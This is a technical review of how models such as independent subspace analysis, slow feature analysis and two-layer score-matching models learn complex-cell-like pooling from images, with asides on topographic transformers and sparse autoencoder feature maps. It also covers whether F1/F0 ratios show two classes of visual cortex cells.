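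The signals from the heartbeat and a digital watch one metre from the sensors were also next to each other on the ring. They are unrelated, but every position on a ring has two neighbours, so even an unrelated signal has to go next to something. Repeating the analysis from other starting points showed that this pairing was a coincidence. The muscle cluster appeared practically every time and the eye cluster quite often, while the heartbeat and the watch did not consistently end up together.

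### Do neighbouring cortical cells differ in phase?

Two years before topographic ICA, *Functional Micro-Organization of Primary Visual Cortex* (DeAngelis, Ghose and colleagues, 1999) compared pairs of simple cells that were close enough together for one electrode to record both. The researchers flashed small light and dark bars at random places and mapped each cell's receptive field from the bars that preceded its firing. The sample contained 45 pairs from adult cats and 21 from four-week-old kittens.

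Preferred orientation was strongly clustered among neighbouring cells, and preferred frequency somewhat less so. Phase was not clustered and accounted for most of the difference between neighbours. DeAngelis and colleagues also computed a similarity index for neighbours' whole receptive fields in space and time, which is 1 for identical fields, −1 for fields with light and dark swapped and 0 for fields a quarter cycle apart. The median absolute value was only about 0.2. They suggested that this variety would let the cortex build complex cells efficiently from nearby simple cells. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a similar reason for maps in general, that pooling nearby cells needs less wiring, but they admit that such arguments are speculative.

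Later recordings found some order in phase. According to *Columnar organization of spatial phase in visual cortex* (2015), cells stacked vertically in the cat's cortex differ in phase by less, on average, than the quarter of a cycle expected if phases were random. Phase was still three times as diverse as orientation, so the cortex differs from topographic ICA in degree. An imaging study, *Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex*, found some clusters of cells that respond mainly to the light phase of a stimulus and others that respond mainly to the dark phase. A complex cell that took input from only one such cluster would receive a narrower range of inputs than the model assumes.

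Not every mammal has a clear map. Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, found that two cells' preferences for orientation and frequency become less similar with distance in mice, but only weakly. They call this arrangement a degraded version of the one in higher mammals. Visual cortices therefore can't all need an orderly map to the same degree.

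### Networks trained with a layout

The neurons in an ordinary artificial network aren't arranged in a map. Renumbering the neurons in a layer and reordering their connections to match doesn't change the network's outputs, so neuron 17 is no closer to neuron 18 than to neuron 400. Researchers who want a map have to train the network to form one or calculate one from its activations afterwards.

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) applies the first approach to transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer determines how much one word draws on another by comparing two lists of numbers, a query from the first word and a key from the second. Normally it multiplies each number in the query by the number at the same position in the key. A Topoformer lays both lists out on a square grid and multiplies each number in the key by the sum of the query numbers around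 that position. It also restricts each unit in the layer's output to drawing on nearby units. Both changes encourage neighbouring units to respond alike.

They trained a 16-layer model to fill in missing words and found that nearby units were more correlated than distant ones in every layer. Maps of the last layer showed distinct regions for sentences about living and lifeless things, and for concrete and abstract ones. Contrasts in grammar produced much weaker patterns. The layout reduced performance modestly. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the Topoformer scored 75.3, against 76.9 for a control with the same simplified attention and 78.1 for a model with standard attention. The drop was larger in a small model for classifying film reviews, where accuracy fell from 83 to 75 per cent with both changes in place.

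In *Topographic constraints shape brain-like component structure in auditory models*, Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025) added a penalty to the training of a sound-recognition network without changing its architecture. They arranged the units on a sheet, blurred the weights across it and penalised differences between each unit's weights and the blurred version. Accuracy on tests of speech, music and environmental sounds hardly changed, and the networks predicted human brain scans as well as the ordinary one did. But an ICA-based analysis needed 26 components to account for 80 per cent of the variance in one layer of the ordinary network, and 20 in a network with a moderate penalty. With the penalty, the components also matched recordings from electrodes on the human brain more closely. The evidence comes from one architecture and 165 sounds.

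The change in components is also a drawback for an auditor. Training with a layout produces a different network, whose map can't be used to inspect an existing model trained without one. A smooth map also provides little evidence about the data when training directly rewarded smoothness.

Another difference is that the Topoformer and the auditory networks encourage neighbours to have similar responses or weights, whereas topographic ICA makes neighbours uncorrelated and relates them only through their energies. Pooling nearly identical units reduces noise, but tolerance to phase requires pooling filters that share an orientation and differ in phase. So finding a region for living things in a Topoformer is no reason to expect an equivalent of a complex cell there.

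### Maps of features that fire together

The second approach maps the features a network has already learned, without changing the network. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, applied it to a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on a middle layer of the small language model Gemma-2-2b. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and recorded which features fired in each block. For every pair of features, they calculated the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If two features each fire in 10 of 100 blocks, they would be expected to coincide in one block by chance, which gives a phi of 0. If they coincide in five, phi is 0.44.

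A clustering algorithm then used only these coefficients to divide the features into a few "lobes". With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split roughly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues next asked whether features in the same lobe also have similar directions in the network's activation space. The clustering had not used these directions. A simple classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its direction 74 standard deviations better than it did from random directions. The lobes also matched clusters based on direction 954 standard deviations better than shuffled labels did. These figures rule out chance, but with thousands of features even a loose relationship can be extremely significant. Other measures of co-occurrence gave different boundaries, although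 a lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all of them. Li and colleagues didn't explain why the structure forms.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using a network whose true features are known. They trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. The network has fewer dimensions than words, so the words' directions have to overlap. This overlap can help when words occur together, although the usual account of superposition treats it as interference to be kept small. For example, "Christmas" is more likely to occur in a passage that contains "December", so a direction for "December" that points partly towards "Christmas" improves the reconstruction on average. For 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word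 better in context than when it was the only word in the input.

The amount of sharing depended on the network's capacity and training. Related words formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker ones when it had 800. The clusters at 800 dimensions became clear again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which penalises large weights. Giving d features separate directions needs a total squared weight of about d, while projecting them onto m shared dimensions needs only m, so weight decay favours sharing. The distance between the same words in the same text can therefore differ from one network to another.

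Directions can also form a pattern when no features occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to judge where one American city lies relative to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network learned the cities' coordinates, and a plot along the right two directions reproduced the map of the United States. Nearby cities were close together on the plot because the task required their positions.

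Two directions learned by a sparse autoencoder may look alike partly because the autoencoder blended the features behind them. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found, in toy models and language models, that an autoencoder with fewer features than the network mixes parts of the network's correlated features together. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate this effect from similarity in the language model.

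Features can also form groups by co-activity when their directions show no grouping. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained autoencoders on Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity from about 30 million cells. The learned directions were almost perpendicular, and plots of them showed no visible structure. But a graph of which features fired together divided into 6 to 12 modules per layer, with recognisable themes such as the cell cycle, immune signalling and metabolism. Topographic ICA was designed for this situation, where co-activity carries information that distances between directions do not.

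Such modules may be a weak guide to what unknown features mean. Between 95 and 98.5 per cent of the features without a biological label shared a module with labelled ones, but the modules covered nearly every feature, so Kendiukhov cautions that membership may be almost unavoidable. A module also need not reflect cause and effect. When Kendiukhov compared the features with experiments that had suppressed individual genes, only 3 of 48 genes that regulate others produced a response specific to their known targets. The network had learned which genes are active together, but little about which genes control which.

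An auditor who has found one suspicious feature can use a map to find others to examine, such as features that fire in the same documents. This takes less work than reading thousands of features in arbitrary order. The auditor still has to repeat the analysis with other starting points and neighbourhood sizes to filter out coincidences like the heartbeat and the watch. They then have to intervene on the features to learn whether the network uses them together.

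Finding multidimensional features in this way is harder. "December" and "Christmas" fire together without being two versions of one property. If an autoencoder has split a circle of weekdays into one feature per day, "Monday" and "Thursday" are versions of one property but rarely fire on the same token. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) points out that features which rarely or never occur together may still share dimensions, and that current extraction methods return separate vectors without recording which ones share a subspace. A map based on single tokens would tend to place the weekdays apart, while one based on blocks of 256 tokens could group them together, but with other calendar features as well.

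## How much of the result was built into the model?

Hyvärinen and Hoyer built much of the complex cell into ISA before training it on photographs. They fixed the group size and the squaring and adding that define the energy model, so the resemblance to complex cells is partly a result of those choices. Later studies dropped some of these assumptions or started from different ones, and not all of them produced complex cells.

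### What ISA fixes and what it learns

Each assumption excludes some kind of result, whatever the photographs contain.

| Fixed in advance | What ISA cannot learn as a result |
| --- | --- |
| Squaring of the filter outputs | A unit that responds to a light-dark edge but not to its reverse |
| Addition of the squares with equal weights | A unit in which one filter dominates or suppresses the others |
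| Groups of equal size | Small groups for some patterns and large groups for others |
| One group per filter | A filter that feeds several complex cells |
| A density that depends only on the group norm | That some positions within a group are more common than others |

The photographs determined the filters. In the main run, with 160 filters in 40 groups, ISA had to find a rotation with 12,720 free parameters. Only 240 of these rotate filters within their own groups, which leaves the likelihood unchanged. The rest determine each group's orientation, frequency and location, and which of these properties varies inside the group. The model did build in some tolerance to phase, since even groups of random filters have it.

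Lies and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their comparison of sparseness and slowness. Both versions of their model used an architecture taken from ISA, which guaranteed two-dimensional subspaces with some invariance.

In *A Two-Layer Model of Natural Stimuli Estimated with Score Matching*, Köster and Hyvärinen (2009) objected more broadly that ISA and topographic ICA, which Hyvärinen had helped to invent, fix the second layer in advance. This rules out connections that might describe images better and favours those that physiologists have observed or theorists have proposed. Such a model can't explain why the pooling takes the form it does, because the researcher chose that form in advance.

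### Learning the second layer from photographs

Köster and Hyvärinen kept the layer of filters but replaced the fixed groups with a matrix of weights that the algorithm learns. Unit h computes

u_h = Σᵢ v_hi (wᵢ·x)²,

where no weight v_hi may be negative. The density is

log p(x) = −Σ_h √(u_h + 1) − log Z.

This model is essentially ISA if its weights are equal in size inside fixed blocks and zero elsewhere. Without that restriction, a filter can feed several units by different amounts, and a unit can draw on one filter or all of them.

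This freedom has a cost. Z is the constant that makes the total probability equal to one, and it depends on both layers of weights. For ISA it has a simple formula, but for the general model nobody can calculate it, so the likelihood is out of reach. Score matching, a method that Hyvärinen published in 2005, works with slopes instead. The score ψ is the gradient of log p with respect to the data x. Z does not depend on x, so it drops out. The aim is to make the model's score equal to the score of the true density everywhere. The true score is unknown, but integration by parts turns the squared difference between the two into something that samples alone can supply:

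J = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ [∂ψᵢ/∂xᵢ + ½ψᵢ²] + constant.

A one-dimensional bell curve shows that this works. Its log density is log p(x) = −λx²/2 − log Z, so the score is −λx and the score's derivative is −λ. J is then ½λ² times the average of x², minus λ, which is smallest when λ is one divided by the average of x². If x² averages 4, this gives the correct value of λ, 0.25, without computing Z.

The second layer's weights also need a constraint. Without one, the algorithm could make the code sparse by keeping some units always active and others always silent, whatever the image. Köster and Hyvärinen made each unit's weights add up to one. Because every squared filter output averages one after whitening, this constraint gives every unit the same average output.

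They first tried the algorithm on artificial data from the ISA model, with 21 signals in seven groups of three. It recovered the groups both when each unit started with a single filter of its own and when the second layer started from random weights, but the random start took about ten times as many iterations.

The main experiment used 20,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, reduced to 120 dimensions, with 120 filters and 120 units. Köster and Hyvärinen first trained the filters with each unit using a single filter, which amounts to ordinary ICA. In one version they then trained both layers together, and in the other they froze the filters and trained only the pooling weights. Training took about 300 hours on a Pentium IV.

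The learned units pooled a few filters with similar orientations, frequencies and locations but different phases. More than 10,000 of the 14,400 possible connections had weights in the lowest bin of the histogram. The model did not require units to pool so few filters or filters of one orientation, so their grouping is better evidence than ISA's grouping that the structure comes from the photographs.

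Training the layers together also made the units much more tolerant of phase. With frozen filters, the responses of the most tolerant tenth of units still varied by 40 per cent as phase changed. With joint training, phase had almost no effect on the top tenth, while selectivity for position, orientation and frequency fell only slightly. Joint training had let the filters adapt to the pooling, so grouping filters that are already trained can understate the invariance available. However, Köster and Hyvärinen note that a similar model by Osindero and colleagues (2006) gave much the same results whether or not the layers were trained together.

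The starting point affected the outcome. The runs on photographs started with one filter per unit, and each unit was still strongly connected to its original filter at the end. Results on artificial data suggest that the starting point matters little when the data consist of separate groups, but photographs may not have that structure.

The limit on the weights mattered more. Suppose a unit pools four filters equally. If its weights must add up to one, each is 0.25 and the unit's average output is 1. If the squares of the weights must add up to one instead, each weight is 0.5 and the average output is 2, so units that pool many filters no longer have the same average output as units that pool few. With the second rule, the algorithm failed to find all the components in the artificial data. On photographs, it produced two populations of units. One pooled very few filters, and the other pooled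 many and was less selective for location. Both kept their tuning for orientation and frequency and still resembled complex cells. But the number of filters a unit pooled depended on a rule with no obvious counterpart in the images or the cortex.

### What happens when weights can be negative

Köster and Hyvärinen still squared the filter outputs and allowed only positive weights. In additional runs they removed the restriction on sign, and the complex cells disappeared. With a density that was sparse for both positive and negative outputs, some units subtracted one filter's energy from another's. Algebra turns such a difference into a product:

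a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b).

A unit of this kind is active only when both factors are active. Changing the sign of one weight is also enough to remove the unit's tolerance to phase. For a cosine and a sine filter, the difference of squares is cos²φ − sin²φ = cos 2φ, which varies between 1 and −1 as the phase changes.

Another density, sparse only for positive outputs, produced units with one or a few strong positive inputs and many weak negative ones. Köster and Hyvärinen thought these might correspond to suppression by the surroundings of a receptive field, or to a form of contrast control. The additional runs also used random starting weights, the rule on squared weights, and a different function in place of squaring, so the sign restriction may not account for the whole difference.

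Köster and Hyvärinen concluded that the results depend very much on the assumed density, and they saw no principled way to choose it. They kept the positive weights partly because the resulting units looked most like the visual cortex, which is close to the reasoning they had criticised in ISA. They also gave an argument that doesn't rely on physiology. Earlier work had found strong positive correlations between filter energies in natural images, and positive weights suit these.

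### Does pooling describe images better?

Another way to test the assumptions is to compare the probabilities that different versions of the model assign to photographs. Hyvärinen and Köster (2007), in *Complex cell pooling and the statistics of natural images*, kept ISA's separate groups but estimated the group size and the function applied to the filter outputs from the data. Pooling gave a considerably higher likelihood than ICA, squaring was the best function, and the best groups were fairly large. These results support two of the choices built into ISA.

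The large groups are surprising, especially the peak of 32 filters per group in the textbook by Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, because units in the two-layer model pooled only a handful of filters. Part of the explanation may be that groups in ISA can't overlap. If a filter's energy is correlated with that of many others, the two-layer model can represent this with several small, overlapping pools, while ISA can do so only by putting all the filters in one big group. There may be no single "true" group size.

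Contrast offers a less flattering explanation. A patch with strong contrast drives nearly all filters at once, whatever their orientation, and a large group captures this effect. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) showed how much the effect can explain by fitting a density that depends only on the length of the whole whitened patch. In ISA's terms, this density puts every filter into one group. It has two parameters and gives the same result for any rotation of the filters, so edge detectors do no better than random patterns. ICA on the same patches of 7 by 7 grey pixels has more than a thousand parameters. On new patches, coding took 1.65 bits per component with the two-parameter model and 1.85 with ICA, where lower is better. It took 1.94 with a random rotation of the whitened data whose outputs were treated as independent.

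Shared contrast could produce part of ISA's gain in likelihood over ICA, even though Hyvärinen's group reduced differences in contrast before fitting their models. So the higher likelihood is not enough to show that phase pooling is responsible.

A popular explanation of oriented filters is that they make the cortical code less redundant. Eichhorn and colleagues, who were mainly interested in simple cells, measured redundancy using the multi-information, which is the sum of the outputs' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero when the outputs are independent. In grey images, whitening followed by a random rotation reduced the multi-information by 3.13 bits per component. ICA's oriented filters removed a further 0.08 bits, or 2.39 per cent of the total reduction. For colour images the share was 3.20 per cent. Larger patches gave similar results. Earlier researchers had reported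 an advantage of more than 100 per cent with the same colour images.

They also checked directly whether ICA's outputs are independent, and found that they are not. If the outputs were independent, shuffling each one separately across patches would not change the distribution of their random mixtures. But after shuffling, the mixtures followed almost a bell curve, whereas the same mixtures of the real outputs had a sparse distribution.

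Sinz and Bethge (2008) separated the two influences in *The Conjoint Effect of Divisive Normalization and Orientation Selectivity on Redundancy Reduction*. They found that contrast gain control, which scales responses according to overall contrast, could remove a substantial amount of redundancy, while orientation selectivity could remove very little.

A gain of 0.08 bits is small but not noise, since the standard error was about a hundredth of that. Photographs determine the oriented filters in a repeatable way. But if edges are only slightly better than random patterns by this measure, it is hard to believe that the measure alone drove the evolution or development of the cortex. Other assumptions in the model can also shift the optimum more easily when it is this shallow.

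### Learning from signals that change over time

Several researchers reached complex cells, or something close to them, without ISA's fixed groups. Hurri and Hyvärinen, in *Temporal Coherence, Natural Image Sequences, and the Visual Cortex*, used natural films. They looked for filters whose responses stay strong or stay weak for a while, even if the sign keeps changing. An output of 3, −3, 2, −3 followed by a run of zeros has this property. To find such filters, they maximised

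Σₖ E[g(yₖ(t)) · g(yₖ(t − Δt))],

where yₖ is the output of filter k, Δt is 40 milliseconds and g is a function such as squaring that disregards the sign. The result was small, oriented filters like those of sparse coding.

Their second model also learned how filters are related. It predicts the strength of each output from the strengths of all outputs one step earlier:

|y(t)| = M|y(t − Δt)| + v(t),

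where v is noise and the signs are random. A large entry in the matrix M means that strong activity in one filter tends to precede strong activity in another. Starting from random filters, Hurri and Hyvärinen updated M and the filters in turn. When they plotted filters with large entries close together, neighbours mostly had similar orientations and nearby locations. These are the simple cells that a complex cell would need as inputs, and nobody had assigned them to groups. The absolute values and random signs, however, already assume that the sign of a response carries no useful information. Hurri and Hyvärinen also devised the objective for this second model by trial and checked it on simulated data, without deriving it from the probability model.

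Slow feature analysis makes fewer assumptions about pooling. Wiskott and Sejnowski had developed the algorithm by 2002, and Wiskott used it to learn invariances from artificial stimuli on a one-dimensional retina, before Berkes and Wiskott moved on to natural images. It searches for functions y of the input that minimise the average squared rate of change,

Δ(y) = ⟨ẏ²⟩,

where ẏ is the rate of change of y and the brackets mean an average over time. Each y has to average zero, have variance one and be uncorrelated with the functions already found. A constant output is therefore not allowed. Nor can a unit become slow by averaging over a long stretch of time, because it sees at most two successive frames.

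Berkes and Wiskott allowed every polynomial of degree two, that is, any weighted combination of pixel values, their squares and their products. The algorithm calculates all these terms, then finds the combinations whose values change most slowly with one standard matrix calculation, so it can't get stuck in a local optimum. Suppose a grating drifts quickly while its amplitude A changes slowly. The outputs A cos φ and A sin φ oscillate, and their separate squares oscillate twice as fast, but the sum of the squares is A², which changes slowly. Selecting for slowness therefore yields the energy model, which computes this sum, from a huge number of possible polynomials.

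The learned units also showed effects that ISA's units cannot produce, all of which appear in recorded complex cells. Some responded less when a grating extended beyond a certain length or width, some preferred one direction of motion, and some were suppressed by stripes at another orientation. Most of these effects require negative weights, so the restriction that made the two-layer model look like visual cortex also prevents it from reproducing some of what complex cells do.

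Berkes and Wiskott ran control experiments to find out where the result came from. They had made their films by moving, rotating and zooming a window over 36 photographs, so they tested each kind of change separately. Movement alone produced striped units whose responses changed little with phase. Rotation alone produced circular patterns and zooming alone produced spots, neither of which resembles the receptive fields in primary visual cortex. They then replaced the photographs with random noise that had the same average power at each spatial frequency. The noise contained no edges or objects, but the units were almost the same. For all but two of them, the response varied with phase by less than 14 per cent of its mean.

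The noise control changes what the match with complex cells can be evidence for. In this method, the invariance comes from the simplest statistics of the images and from the movement, which the researchers supplied. ISA must use different information, because it could learn nothing from such noise if the noise is Gaussian.

In an extreme case, Lies and colleagues moved patches of noise whose opposite edges were joined, so whatever left one side came back on the other. Their slowness method recovered the sine and cosine waves of the Fourier transform almost exactly, as the mathematics of cyclic shifts predicts for any images.

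### Pooling by discarding detail

Hosoya and Hyvärinen (2016), in *Learning Visual Spatial Pooling by Strong PCA Dimension Reduction*, learned spatial pooling without films or a sparse density for groups. They objected to squaring because a single neuron cannot turn a strongly negative input into a strongly positive output. But squaring is hard to remove from ISA, because if the method set negative outputs to zero instead, it could make the pooled values small by learning meaningless filters whose outputs are usually negative.

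Their alternative begins with 192 filters from ordinary ICA and sets negative outputs to zero. Principal component analysis then finds the main patterns in which these outputs vary together. Hosoya and Hyvärinen kept the top 24 patterns and discarded the other 168. If the rows of E are the patterns they kept, the pooling weights are

P = EᵀE.

The top patterns are coarse, with filters of similar orientation responding together over a broad area. The later patterns describe fine detail. Removing them turns each filter's output into a weighted average over filters with similar orientations and nearby positions. All the resulting units were relatively insensitive to phase, but few were completely insensitive. They became almost perfectly insensitive when Hosoya and Hyvärinen used absolute values instead of setting negative values to zero.

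The method works only with a nonlinear step before the pooling, because ICA's raw outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which leaves no pattern for principal component analysis to find. The researcher's choices also determine the amount of invariance. Pools were wider when 12 patterns were kept than when 24 were, and narrower with 48. Whitening without discarding any patterns eliminated the pooling. Weighting each pattern by its variance caused so much pooling that the units lost their selectivity.

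Hosoya and Hyvärinen also list Karklin and Lewicki's 2009 model among those that learn phase-tolerant pooling from still images. It doesn't square filter outputs explicitly, but they point out that its probability formula leads to similar computations. By contrast, according to Köster and Hyvärinen, about half of the second-layer units in Karklin and Lewicki's 2005 model drew on a large fraction of all the filters and described broad properties of the image instead of one orientation at one place.

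### A method that could have found complex cells but did not

The most direct test of ISA's constraints came from Lindgren and Hyvärinen, in *Emergence of conjunctive visual features by quadratic independent component analysis*, in 2006. They used still photographs and a sparseness goal, as ISA does, but allowed each unit to be any quadratic function of the pixels:

s = xᵀHx + l·x.

H holds a weight for every pair of pixels and l a weight for every single pixel. Rewriting H in terms of its eigenvectors vⱼ, which are perpendicular patterns, gives

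s = Σⱼ αⱼ(vⱼ·x)² + l·x.

An energy detector is a special case with two equal, positive α's and nothing else. The method could therefore have found complex cells.

Lindgren and Hyvärinen took 300,000 patches of 9 by 9 pixels, calculated all 3,402 squares, products and single pixel values for each, reduced them to 400 dimensions and ran ICA. In the typical unit, two α's were much larger than the rest and had opposite signs, so the unit computed a difference of squares, which is equivalent to the product of two filter outputs. This product alone reproduced the unit's responses to new patches with an average error of 12 per cent of their variance. The two filters usually looked like simple cells. In some units they lay along the same line, making the unit a very selective edge detector, while in others they were closer to perpendicular and the unit responded to corners and angles, which some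 cells in V2, the next visual area, prefer.

The units had no tolerance to shifts. Their responses were strongly invariant only to reversing light and dark, at least partly because the model uses squares.

When a method allows products of filters, maximising sparseness may favour them because they are rarely active. Suppose two filters each respond strongly to a tenth of all patches, independently of each other. A unit that requires both to respond strongly is active on only 1 per cent of patches, while a unit that accepts either is active on 19 per cent. Tolerance to phase requires accepting either filter, so searching only for rare responses works against it. ISA avoids this because its units can't multiply filters, and because its groups have to share a fixed amount of energy on each patch. Lindgren and Hyvärinen similarly concluded that still images and sparseness may not produce invariance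 unless something else constrains the model.

When Lindgren and Hyvärinen applied the method to white noise instead of photographs, the units had no clear product structure, so the photographs had some influence on the result. But they could not rule out that the method just multiplies pairs of sparse filters picked more or less at random after the reduction to 400 dimensions. The two-layer model later produced similar products without that reduction when it allowed negative weights. This makes the reduction a less likely cause of the products, but doesn't show that the particular pairs mean anything.

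Quadratic methods have also sometimes disagreed with one another. Berkes and Wiskott describe a 2003 study by Hashimoto in which ICA on quadratic functions produced squared simple cells, while a slowness method produced a few complex cells among many units without clear structure. They suspected that Hashimoto's patches were too small for the amount of movement, or that the search had stopped at a local optimum.

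### How much agreement among methods proves

The agreement between ISA, temporal coherence, slow features and strong dimension reduction is meaningful because they are not all the same calculation. ISA ignores the order of the images, while slow feature analysis depends on it and works even on noise. A plausible common cause of the agreement lies in the images, where a strong edge produces energy correlations among filters and usually stays in view for a moment. The photographs and films do contain these shared bursts of energy. A 2003 framework, which Hyvärinen describes as unifying in *Publications*, combines sparseness, temporal coherence and complex-cell pooling in one model.

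That is a narrower claim than saying that images contain complex cells. The successful methods all include something that favours summing across phase, such as positive weights, a penalty on change during movement, or the removal of fine detail. Two methods without such an ingredient found products instead. If agreement between methods were enough to show that a unit is the natural one, the product detectors would qualify too. Image statistics show which filters are active together, but whether to add their energies, subtract them or multiply the outputs depends on what the unit is for.

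Resemblance to the cortex is even weaker evidence for any one learning principle, because many principles lead to it. A cortex might not even need a rule for choosing a complex cell's inputs. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* (2021) describes how a complex cell could pool nearby simple cells at random. In an orderly orientation map like the cat's, this would make the cell selective for orientation and tolerant of phase. In the mouse's less orderly map, random pooling would make the cell less selective for orientation, so some form of input selection would have to replace it.

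More detailed comparisons can separate the candidates. Lies and colleagues used random noise as the stimulus to count how many independent patterns affect a cell's response. In the 130 recorded cells they used for comparison, only a few patterns had a significant effect. Units trained with slow feature analysis on moving photographs, with 100 dimensions available, averaged about 80 such patterns.

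## Do recordings show two kinds of cell?

Researchers judged ISA and its relatives by how closely their units resembled complex cells. This comparison assumes that complex cells are a distinct type, as Hubel and Wiesel concluded from receptive fields they mapped by hand. Physiologists later classified cells by the ratio F1/F0 instead, and found two clear groups. But calculating this ratio can produce two groups even from cells that vary smoothly.

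### A ratio with a border at 1

To obtain the ratio, a physiologist moves a grating steadily across a cell's receptive field, so that its phase runs through the full cycle again and again. In *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells*, the researchers averaged the firing over one cycle of the grating, in 16 time bins, and subtracted the rate at which the cell fires without a stimulus. They then split the remaining response R into waves:

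R(φ) = F0 + F1 cos(φ − φ₀) + faster waves.

F0 is the mean response, and F1 is the size of the part that rises and falls once per cycle. A complex cell that fires at the same rate at every phase has an F1 of 0, so its F1/F0 ratio is also 0. A simple cell might follow the upper half of a cosine wave of height A and stay silent for the rest of the cycle. Its F0 is then A/π and its F1 is A/2, so its ratio is π/2, or about 1.57. The ratio approaches 2 for a cell that fires only in one very short burst per cycle. By convention, a cell is classed as simple if its ratio is above 1 and complex if it is below 1.

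Histograms of the ratio usually have two peaks. The histogram for the primate cells had a gap at 1. In *Binocular Neurons in Parastriate Cortex*, a study of 37 cells from an area next to the cat's primary visual cortex, one peak lay between 0.2 and 0.6 and the other between 1.6 and 2.0. *Spatial Overlap of ON and OFF Subregions and Its Relation to Response* (Mata and Ringach, 2005) reports that some researchers regarded this pattern as proof of two classes of cell.

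### How an even spread turns into two peaks

Mechler and Ringach argued in 2002 that the two peaks could come from a single population. A cell fires only when the voltage across its membrane exceeds a threshold, so the spikes show only part of what the voltage does. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* describes the situation with one quantity,

χ = (threshold − mean voltage) / A,

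where A is now the amplitude with which the voltage swings as the grating drifts. If the firing rate is proportional to the voltage above threshold, the ratio depends on χ alone.

When χ is −1 or lower, the voltage never drops below the threshold. The whole wave shows up in the firing, and F1/F0 is simply 1/|χ|. When χ is between −1 and 1, the threshold cuts off the bottom of the wave. With θ = arccos χ, the ratio becomes

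F1/F0 = (θ − sin θ cos θ) / (sin θ − θ cos θ).

A cell with χ above 1 never fires, so nobody can calculate its ratio.

| χ | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1/F0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.79 |

The ratio rises by only 0.08 when χ goes from −4 to −3, but by 0.65 when χ goes from −1.5 to −0.5. The curve is steepest at χ = −1, where the ratio is at its conventional border of 1. The histogram therefore spreads cells near the border thinly and squeezes together cells further away.

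If 100 cells have values of χ spread evenly between −4 and 1, they don't form separate groups, but their ratios fall into the following bins.

| F1/F0 | 0–0.4 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.8–1.2 | 1.2–1.6 | 1.6–2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cells | 30 | 25 | 11 | 15 | 19 |

The range of χ in this example is arbitrary, and it affects the height of the left-hand peak. A population concentrated tightly around χ = −1 would give a single peak. The arithmetic still shows that two peaks with a dip at 1 are poor evidence for two kinds of cell, but it doesn't show that the cortex has only one kind.

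### Looking beneath the threshold

To check this, Priebe and colleagues recorded the voltage itself in 2004, using electrodes inside cells. They found that the ratio had two peaks when they calculated it from spikes but only one when they calculated it from the voltage. A detailed simulation, *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex*, reproduces both results.

A single peak can also hide two groups of cells. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped distributions of the same width merge into one peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. In the simulation, most cells in layer 4, where much of the input from the eyes arrives, were simple, while most cells in layers 2 and 3 were complex, as physiologists also observe in cats. The pooled voltage ratios still had one peak, so cells can differ systematically in their location and inputs without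 producing two peaks on this measure.

Another objection is that F1/F0 only indirectly measures what Hubel and Wiesel looked at, which was whether the parts of the field that respond to light and to dark are separate. Mata and Ringach cite recordings from awake animals in which the ratio did not correlate well with the overlap of these parts. Perhaps measuring the overlap directly would reveal the two classes.

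Mata and Ringach tested this on 300 cells in anaesthetised macaques. They flashed small bright and dark dots and made two maps for each cell, h_ON from the bright dots that preceded its spikes and h_OFF from the dark ones. One measure of separation was

Σ|h_ON − h_OFF| / (Σ|h_ON| + Σ|h_OFF|),

which is 0 if the maps are identical and 1 if each is the negative of the other. Another was the distance between the centres of the two excitatory regions, divided by their average size. Most measures of overlap had two peaks, as did F1/F0 in the 98 cells for which they calculated it, and all of these measures were correlated. The distance, however, had one peak.

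The measures can disagree because the first stays at 1 once two regions no longer overlap, whereas the distance keeps growing as they move further apart. Mata and Ringach built a model in which each cell adds together one ON region and one OFF region, with separations drawn from the measured, single-peaked distribution. It reproduced the two peaks in the overlap measures and the correlations between them. However, the distance leaves out cells that respond only to bright dots or only to dark ones, so its single peak doesn't describe the whole sample.

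The threshold does not fully explain a cell's ratio either. In cats, 114 of 365 complex cells had a higher ratio at low contrast, according to *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex of mouse, cat*. The threshold could cause some of this increase, since a low-contrast grating raises the mean voltage less. But *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* reports the same shift in the voltage of mouse cells. As contrast fell, the mean response to the grating shrank while the modulation stayed about the same. The inputs to these cells must therefore contribute to the change. Because the ratio can change with contrast, a cell near the border can be complex at high contrast and simple at low contrast.

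Fournier, Monier and colleagues, in *Hidden Complexity of Synaptic Receptive Fields in Cat V1*, separated the synaptic input of cat cells into a part that behaves like a simple cell and a part that behaves like a complex one. Cells differed in the balance of the two parts. This favours a continuum over two distinct types of input, though cells could still cluster at certain balances.

The peaks in F1/F0 are therefore much weaker evidence for two classes than they once seemed, though the differences between layers remain. Researchers still routinely use the ratio to classify cells. *Non-linearity of spatial integration varies across layers of primary visual cortex*, a 2025 study with electrodes inside cells, sorted its cells this way and found that the result agreed with maps of their receptive fields. The ratio works well enough as a label for cells far from the border between the classes.

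### Which patterns drive a cell?

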